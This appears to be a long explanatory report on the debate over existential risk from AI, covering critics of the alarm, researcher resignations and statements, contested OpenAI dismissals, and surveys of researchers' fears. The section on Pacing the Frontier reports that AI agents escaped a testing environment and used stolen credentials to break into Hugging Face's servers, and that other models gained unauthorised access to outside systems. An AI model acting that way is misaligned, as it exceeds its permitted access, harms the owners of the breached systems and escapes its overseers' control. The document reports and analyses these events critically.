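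Some of the support Ng cited was weaker. He repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic, with examples such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. Those examples were all fears that proved unfounded. Early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were correct, and choosing examples like these would suggest the opposite lesson. Ng also cited a claim by the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, which only a survey could settle, that a large, quiet majority of the AI community was busy building useful software and did not share the views of a loud minority.

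Later in 2023 the magazine Noema published a fuller reply, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Richards and two other academics at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, wrote it with Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president. They accepted that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity but thought it extremely unlikely. One species drives another extinct, they wrote, by taking its resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. They argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

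A checkpoint helps only if people stop at it, but companies would automate mines and factories for profit, and each step might look harmless at the time. Richards and colleagues also considered whether an AI might manipulate people into doing the physical work. They said the best protection is to tackle the scams and false information that AI already produces. That is sensible, but they gave no reason to think that defences against today's scams would work against an AI much cleverer than a human scammer.

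Richards and colleagues' other main argument was that focusing on extinction takes attention from other harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, so making extinction a global priority lowers the priority of something else. Measures to prevent extinction can also conflict with measures against other harms. Restricting the open release of AI models might make a runaway system less likely, but it could also hamper efforts to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues did not provide measurements of how much attention is diverted, but experimenters have since tried to measure it.

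They criticised those raising the alarm but thought most of them were sincere, and they wanted some research on extinction to continue. They also noted that leading figures in AI ethics had signed neither of the 2023 letters, and they regretted the split. They thought many people in AI ethics were too quick to dismiss progress in AI altogether.

Later events have weakened one of their inferences. They observed that most AI researchers kept working and did not want their field regulated like nuclear weapons research, and concluded that researchers must, at some level, regard extinction as a distant prospect. Three years later, more than a thousand people who build AI asked for the means to slow it down, and most of them stayed in their jobs.

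### *Pacing the Frontier*

Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left the same month. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He was referring to a series of connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*.

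In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task, as ABC News reported. Within about a week, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would be needed to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems carry it out themselves. They argued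 that no company or country would slow down alone, because each feared its competitors.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leike, by then at Anthropic, also signed. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories, about a third, were OpenAI staff, and they credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense.

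The signatories asked only for the tools to slow AI down, not for anyone to use them. They named no speed limit, no date and no warning sign that should trigger a slowdown. They promised nothing on their companies' behalf, though several of them were in a position to do so. They did not mention extinction, lost jobs or bias. The statement was open enough to be signed both by people who wanted to halt AI research immediately and by people who were happy with the current pace but wanted to be able to slow it later.

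John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot.'" The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving thought the companies exaggerated how much the problem was one of coordination, since anyone doing something very dangerous can simply slow down. In September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

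### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the posts.

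His accusation was more limited than the widely repeated phrases suggested. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he did not call it fake. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

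Coxon also explained why researchers who say they fear AI keep building it, which had led Richards and colleagues to doubt that fear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they thought that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Someone who reasons this way can be very frightened and still keep working, so staying in the job is weak evidence that a researcher is unafraid.

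More senior people supported Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend (alignment science), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, echoed Coxon's account. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

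Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". He had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many of his former colleagues were "terrified". He had worked under Hubinger and said that "he means it" when Hubinger gives a figure above 10%.

Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly a million for Sharma's, though all three gave much the same warning. Politicians of both American parties responded almost at once. Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed, because Americans had turned against AI data centres during 2026 and many were ready to distrust the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", a term coined by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible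 simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

The public may not have known what to do with the warning. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon had addressed his closing appeal to fellow researchers, but Benton suggested that the public ask companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments.

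### Bengio's call and the OpenAI dismissals

On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later he urged the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, to leave the frontier labs if they truly put safety first. He thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He granted that there were "real reasons" to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He could also offer those who left an alternative, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and needs staff.

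His appeal appeared on 8 October, the same day that three dismissed OpenAI researchers published their letter. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the third, Wang, was a program manager on its safety team. None of them had resigned in protest or posted a warning like Coxon's.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but did not say what the violations were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It publicly denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and added that the work required "a high degree of trust".

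The researchers said Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in independently. He says the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

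Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that humans can still check what a model is doing, partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He says that senior people supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported concerns about how well people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model.

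The two accounts overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Balesni agrees that he shared material outside the company. Both acts might break a confidentiality rule if it is read strictly, but a company can also enforce a genuine rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has published neither the rules nor the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced its rules selectively here. The effect on other staff depends less on who is right, because employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong have good reason to avoid outside evaluators altogether.

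On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### Two critics of the alarm

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball wrote that reporters had been far too trusting because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a political scramble by repeating claims that others had made for years. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

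Ball argues that the industry has been free to set the terms of the debate. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that it presents technical progress as almost a law of nature. People who accept both ideas will look to the inventors for rescue and never ask whether anyone should build the technology. He therefore thinks that arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 10% concedes too much.

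His complaint about expertise is fair. Coxon knew how companies train models and how his colleagues talked, but he had no special knowledge of how a civilisation might end. A figure such as "greater than 10%" is a personal judgement, and Hubinger presented it as one. *Newsnight* could have asked him or Hinton what it was based on.

Ball is less persuasive about where the story began. He writes that the AI industry imposed it, yet he also names Bostrom and Hawking, neither of whom sold AI. There was no AI industry when Turing predicted that machines would take control. In 2009 the field's own panel told the public not to worry, and in 2015 Ng, then chief scientist of an AI company, dismissed the fear with a joke about Mars. The companies adopted a fear that other people had developed. They may have reshaped it to suit themselves, particularly by suggesting that only they can be trusted to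 build the technology safely, but that is a less serious charge than having started it.

In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) argues that "blindly believing" people who say that AI could kill everyone means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. This is the earlier argument about distraction, applied to an audience instead of a regulator. Blind belief is hard to defend, but someone could weigh Hubinger's reasons carefully, find them convincing, and still worry about their job. The two fears may be connected, because the rapid automation that alarmed the signatories in July could also disrupt work.

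### Are the warnings marketing?

Ball and Albergotti could be right even if no one is lying. Other critics go further and treat the warnings as advertising. Their charge depends on four claims: that companies gain when people think AI is dangerous, that the people giving the warnings share in the gain, that they give the warnings for this reason, and that the warnings are therefore false.

Companies can gain from fear. AI firms have at times stressed the threat to humanity themselves, which sceptics see as a way to make their products seem all-powerful (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Talk of extinction can also distract from rules that would cost companies more, a concern Ng raised in 2023 when he cited an article in The Atlantic that called such talk "a decoy". A strict privacy law might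 cost a software company a great deal, while a rule against letting AI launch nuclear missiles on its own would cost it nothing.

But fear also threatens these businesses. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so legal caution may explain the warning as much as conviction does, but it seems unlikely to help sell shares. Companies have not encouraged every warning, either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. A company might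 well like having a vague reputation for building something powerful but still object to a specific finding that it is building it badly.

The charge that people profit from their own warnings fits some of them better than others. It has some force against the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, most of whom still worked for the companies and some of whom helped to run them. It fits Coxon poorly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. He did still own shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives. Axios noted that researchers who quit Google over safety had left after years of work, and so presumably after their shares had vested. Leaving would then have cost them less, though they were not necessarily less sincere.

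Non-profits and universities have interests too. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero, funding that would be harder to justify if nobody feared AI. The three people OpenAI dismissed lost a great deal, but not by choice, so losing their jobs cannot prove their sincerity in the way that giving up shares can.

Much of the evidence about motive comes from the people under suspicion, and a dishonest person would give the same assurances as an honest one. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt," and OpenAI and DeepMind researchers made the same point in videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

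Other evidence that the fear is sincere is stronger. Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to more fear in private, whereas people using fear to sell something would do the reverse. He is the only source for those conversations, although Benton describes former colleagues similarly. Benton also pointed out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before language models were lucrative. The more careful critics do not dispute sincerity. Richards and colleagues thought most of the people raising the alarm meant it, and Ball thinks the technology companies have come to believe their own myth.

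None of this shows that the warnings are true, since sincere people are often wrong. The accusation that a warning is marketing is most useful when applied to a particular announcement that outsiders cannot check, because the company's word is then the main evidence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August, so readers had more than a press release to rely on.

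### Five academics answer a worried public

A week after Coxon's posts, the University of Washington published UW News' *Q&A* (2026), in which five of the university's AI researchers responded to the new wave of fear. The university's writer introduced them by noting that many experts regarded "these Terminator-esque claims" as distractions from the real risks of current systems, so frightened readers saw their fear compared to a film before they saw any argument. The researchers were more careful. The first question was how alarming they found the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. All five treated the break-ins as a real problem, but they disagreed about what the problem was.

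Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was "somewhat alarmed" because companies were running complex, connected systems without the ordinary safeguards and audits, not because she imagined a runaway AI. She said the outcome would surprise no security expert and that people were sensationalising it as AI risk. Aylin Caliskan of the Information School agreed that anyone who connects such a system to other complex systems should expect unforeseen exploits "by default".

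Noah Smith, who is also the university's vice provost for AI, wanted more information. "We've been told that the beast got out of the cage," he said, but not enough about the cage. The risk depends on what tools, permissions and safeguards the agents had, and he cited Anthropic's own finding that the alarming behaviour varied greatly with the set-up. He drew no firm conclusion. His caution is a sound reading of the evidence, but it may be less reassuring than it seems, because companies sell agents on the tools and access they can use.

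Ryan Calo, who teaches law, suggested that the story might be marketing. He wondered whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia, the chip maker, bought it. But he also said that "this sort of emergent behavior is concerning". Few people that month both suspected the companies' motives and took the event seriously.

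Chirag Shah, also of the Information School, partly agreed with Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, that the big laboratories were stirring up fear to distract people from the harm they already do. He also agreed with Hinton about the security threat, and did not think he had to choose between the two views. He went furthest of the five, warning that the security problems could be more devastating than other harms and that people might not have time to reverse them.

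The disagreement between Roesner and Shah matters to worried readers because it affects which remedies would work. If these were ordinary security failures, ordinary remedies such as audits and tighter permissions should prevent the next one. But if Shah is right that the damage might come too fast to undo, fixing each failure after it happens will not be enough. The interviews let all five give their reasons, but each spoke only to the interviewer, so nobody had to answer a colleague.

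### What a signature shows, and who is free to sign

The 2023 statement gave no probability of extinction, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign it. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* added personal comments, which show that people with different concerns can sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate "to survive". Dawn Song of Meta wrote about agents that find and exploit flaws in software. Laura Weidinger, a scientist at Google, wrote about making sure the technology serves the public interest, and did not mention catastrophe. Only 76 people left comments, so the reasons of more than a thousand other signatories are unknown.

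Not signing a statement does not show that a researcher is unconcerned. The AI ethics leaders who did not sign in 2023 cared a great deal about the harm AI does. Manning's quiet majority may be content, or may have concerns they have not voiced.

The risk of signing depends on who else has signed. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the statement, as did Anthropic's chief executive, so a junior employee at either company took little risk by signing and might even have felt awkward not signing. Refusing can be harder. In November 2023 OpenAI staff circulated a letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, says he refused to sign. The company later fired him for leaking information, which he disputes, and he believes his refusal was part of the reason. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI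 #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave his account.

Current staff have the most to lose by signing a letter that criticises their employer. Former employees may be freer to sign, but what they know soon goes out of date. In July, 394 people at OpenAI signed a statement that their managers had endorsed. If few of them sign a statement about OpenAI's conduct after the October dismissals, outsiders will not be able to tell how many agree with the company.

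## Surveys of what researchers themselves fear

Surveys, unlike signatures, can test Manning's claim that a quiet majority of AI researchers do not share the fears of a loud minority. The figures from the two largest surveys are accurate but seem to contradict each other. In October 2023, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly (the survey's example was human extinction). In the summer of 2024, 3.4% of those who answered an open question from University College London named existential risk as their greatest worry.

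### The AI Impacts surveys

The 38% comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. She ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2016 she got replies from 352 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those she contacted. In 2022 she got 738 replies from authors at the same two conferences (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which the team wrote to recent authors from six conferences and journals, paid them to take part, and got 2,778 replies (15%).

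The team told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", or machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

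A median of 5% means only that half the respondents wrote 5% or more and half wrote 5% or less; nobody calculated the chance of extinction. Researchers who think such machines will never exist also had to answer as if these machines will exist.

"Extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction, so each respondent also got one of three more direct questions. One was about the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and another was about the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

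These numbers seem rough. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control, but only 47% gave that much to extinction through AI by any route. Loss of control is one of those routes, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the four-point gap could be chance. But respondents who had worked out their estimates carefully should have rated the general danger higher.

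Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Many respondents were therefore both optimistic and pessimistic, though newspapers tend to sort researchers into one group or the other.

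The team also listed eleven harms and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations each reached 73%. Even the lowest-ranked harm exceeded 30%. The answers do not show whether people rated a harm highly because they thought it likely or because it would be terrible.

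Some questions came close to testing whether researchers think it too early to worry about the danger. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument about badly specified objectives and asked respondents for their views. Of those respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Researchers can therefore accept Russell's argument without finding it urgent, which differs from Ng's position in 2023, when he could not see what the danger was.

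The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The team defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so a researcher who worried only about biased hiring programs could have agreed.

The researchers agreed less about how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current pace and 39% chose faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect every project equally, so the usual objection that a company or country slowing down alone would be overtaken did not apply.

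### Do researchers think the fears rest on misunderstanding?

In the 2016 round, Grace asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were "due to misunderstandings of AI research", and what the main misunderstandings were. 118 people answered the first question on a five-point scale, and 74 people wrote replies to the second. Grace (2017) reported that most respondents thought misunderstanding explained much of the concern.

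She admitted that the question was too broad. By "people's concerns", a respondent might have understood either Russell's argument about badly specified objectives or reporters' worries about "killer sex robots".

Grace thought that three of the most common kinds of written answer expressed the same view, that human-level AI must be extremely far away because nobody knows how to build a general intelligence. On this view, the few demonstrations in which AI looks impressive are a large part of everything it can do, and it often fails when the task changes slightly. Grace was worried about AI herself, but she wrote that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and the researchers were wrong about the state of their own field. She tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought.

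But Grace also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. Many of them assumed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so when they met someone who was worried, they concluded that this person expected dangerous AI soon. Two people could then argue about when it would come even though both expected it in the same decade.

The respondents' forecasts later changed more than their opinion of people who worry about AI. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. Meanwhile, the share who attributed people's concerns "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstanding fell only from 59% to 55%.

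Grace had cautioned in 2017 that researchers who blame public concern on misunderstanding may still be concerned themselves, and the 2023 figures support her. If 55% of researchers blamed misunderstanding and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, at least 13% must have done both. These researchers thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons, but still thought there was something to worry about.

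### The London survey

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers to complete an unpaid questionnaire. It did not ask for predictions. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

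The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand, because software had not managed it usefully. They ended up with 51 categories and gave each answer up to three of them. These are some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
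| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Malicious use was the most common worry, but it made up barely a tenth of the answers. One respondent who named it rejected the idea of a rogue superintelligence outright and worried about how criminals, armed forces and companies would use "way more 'stupid' AI". Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%).

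O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" that does harm mainly through the way people use it, and not as a potential superintelligence. The ranking supports this, but in the same survey 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. That result counts against the conclusion, since few people would call such a technology normal. However, the team did not define artificial general intelligence, so respondents may have meant different things by it.

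Researchers' worries varied with their opinions about general intelligence. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Those who thought general intelligence inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Respondents were far more hopeful than the public. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. But when asked to choose harms from a list, both groups had the same top three, which were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, but it suggests that researchers differ from the public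 more in their hopes for AI than in the harms they expect.

### How 3% and 38% can both be true

The 3.4% for existential risk leaves out some people who feared much the same thing. An answer about AI systems escaping human control might have gone into "alignment and control" (4.0%), and one about people losing their power to decide things into "disempowerment" (1.0%). Other likely categories are "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified worries about safety (1.6%). Together with existential risk, these categories total 12.0%.

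That total is a maximum, because one answer could fall into several categories. For example, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8% in the same table, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that slightly under 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. The true share for the five categories related to loss of control and catastrophe must lie between 4.0%, the size of the largest, and 12.0%, or between about 150 and 450 people.

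Even this range is only a guide. One answer under "advanced AI" merely called general intelligence "the most interesting one", which doesn't express a fear of disaster. Conversely, a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under "malicious use", although AI might cause extinction that way.

The larger difference is that the London survey asked researchers to name their greatest worry, while Grace asked them to estimate a probability. A researcher might be almost certain that AI will fill elections with false information and also see a 10% chance that it will end humanity. This researcher may well answer "misinformation" in the London survey, since it is already happening and something can be done about it, and answer 10% in Grace's. They would then count towards both the London survey's 8.8% for misinformation and Grace's 38%, while holding the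 same views throughout.

The London data show that asking researchers for a single worry can miss concerns that most of them share. Only 3.8% of answers concerned inequality, yet a large majority of respondents, when asked directly, worried that AI would harm some people more than others. Only 3.9% named concentrated power, yet most thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 3.4% figure for extinction that nearly all respondents are untroubled by it.

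The two surveys also agree more than their headlines suggest. When Grace and colleagues ranked their eleven harms by how many respondents called each an extreme concern, false information came first and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. In both surveys, researchers placed more immediate harms above AI escaping human control.

That ranking makes the probabilities harder to interpret. If someone really believed there was a 5% chance of everyone dying, it would be strange for them to worry more about fake videos. They may consider the danger distant or beyond their influence, or they may have written 5% because the form required a number, and would not act on it. Neither survey can distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for policy, because a considered estimate of 5% would justify far more precaution than a casual one.

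### The dispute over method

Newspapers reported the 2023 results in January 2024 under headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey had been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues later objected that the survey's framing undermined the value of its findings, because asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They preferred an open question because they wanted to learn what currently troubled researchers. They wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power".

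Grace and colleagues concede much of the point about framing, and their paper contains some of the best evidence for it. They asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second within 34. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than humans. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecast for occupations was 2116, almost seventy years later than the forecast for tasks.

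Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. People who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower figures. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, may be less affected by how a question is asked. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of disaster, the opposite of what one would expect if inexperience with small numbers had inflated the estimates. But people who are already afraid of AI probably think about it more, which weakens this reply.

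The survey is therefore better evidence that many researchers do not rule out extinction than it is for any particular percentage. It is also strong evidence against the idea that almost everyone in the field finds the fear absurd.

The wording of the open question also shaped the results, because "one thing" and "most" forced people to choose. The team then divided related fears among several categories, which made each look less common. The London researchers sometimes went beyond their own data. They asked in the title of the Responsible AI UK article whether AI researchers were concerned about the existential threat, and answered "Our survey suggests not". But they had asked what worried researchers most, so they could not know how many of those who gave other answers were also concerned about extinction.

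Critics also complained about funding. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, and the money for its 2022 and 2023 surveys came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two large funders of AI safety work. The London team has commitments of its own, since it belongs to a centre for responsible innovation and ends its paper with a call for public dialogue. An organisation's interests can affect which questions it asks and which results it puts in the abstract, but they are less likely to affect how strangers answer an online survey. Both teams published their full questions, so critics can check them for slanted wording, and Grace's team also published its anonymised data.

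Self-selection is harder to deal with, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation think. If none of the researchers who didn't reply in 2023 would have given extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, the true share would be about 6% instead of 38%. That assumption is extreme, and Grace and colleagues give reasons to doubt anything close to it. Payment attracted people who had no special interest in the subject. The invitation gave few hints of the topic, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit after learning what it was about. Response rates were also similar across most of the groups of researchers the team compared.

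They also point out that only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so this group could not have produced the result alone. Even if everyone in it had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents would still have done the same.

These checks make a large bias less likely but cannot rule one out. The London survey is more vulnerable to self-selection, because a smaller share of invitees ended up in its final data, participants received no payment, and about 30% of those who started did not finish. Self-selection is therefore a reason to be cautious about both surveys, but not a reason to prefer the London one.

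### Other samples and other wordings

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several earlier surveys, which show how much the answer depends on the question and on who is asked. In a 2019 survey of authors from two machine learning conferences, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with language, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", though only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part. In a forecasting exercise the same year, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%.

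The superforecasters' figure deserves some weight because they, unlike AI researchers, are chosen for their skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in a subject often predict its future badly. But good forecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record doesn't show how well they can predict human extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with about 21% of the public. Only a fifth of the scientists were simply positive. These results agree with Grace's finding that many respondents see some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

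Severin Field surveyed researchers to find out whether they knew the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them conference authors, and 111 (10%) replied. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument Yampolskiy used against LeCun that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

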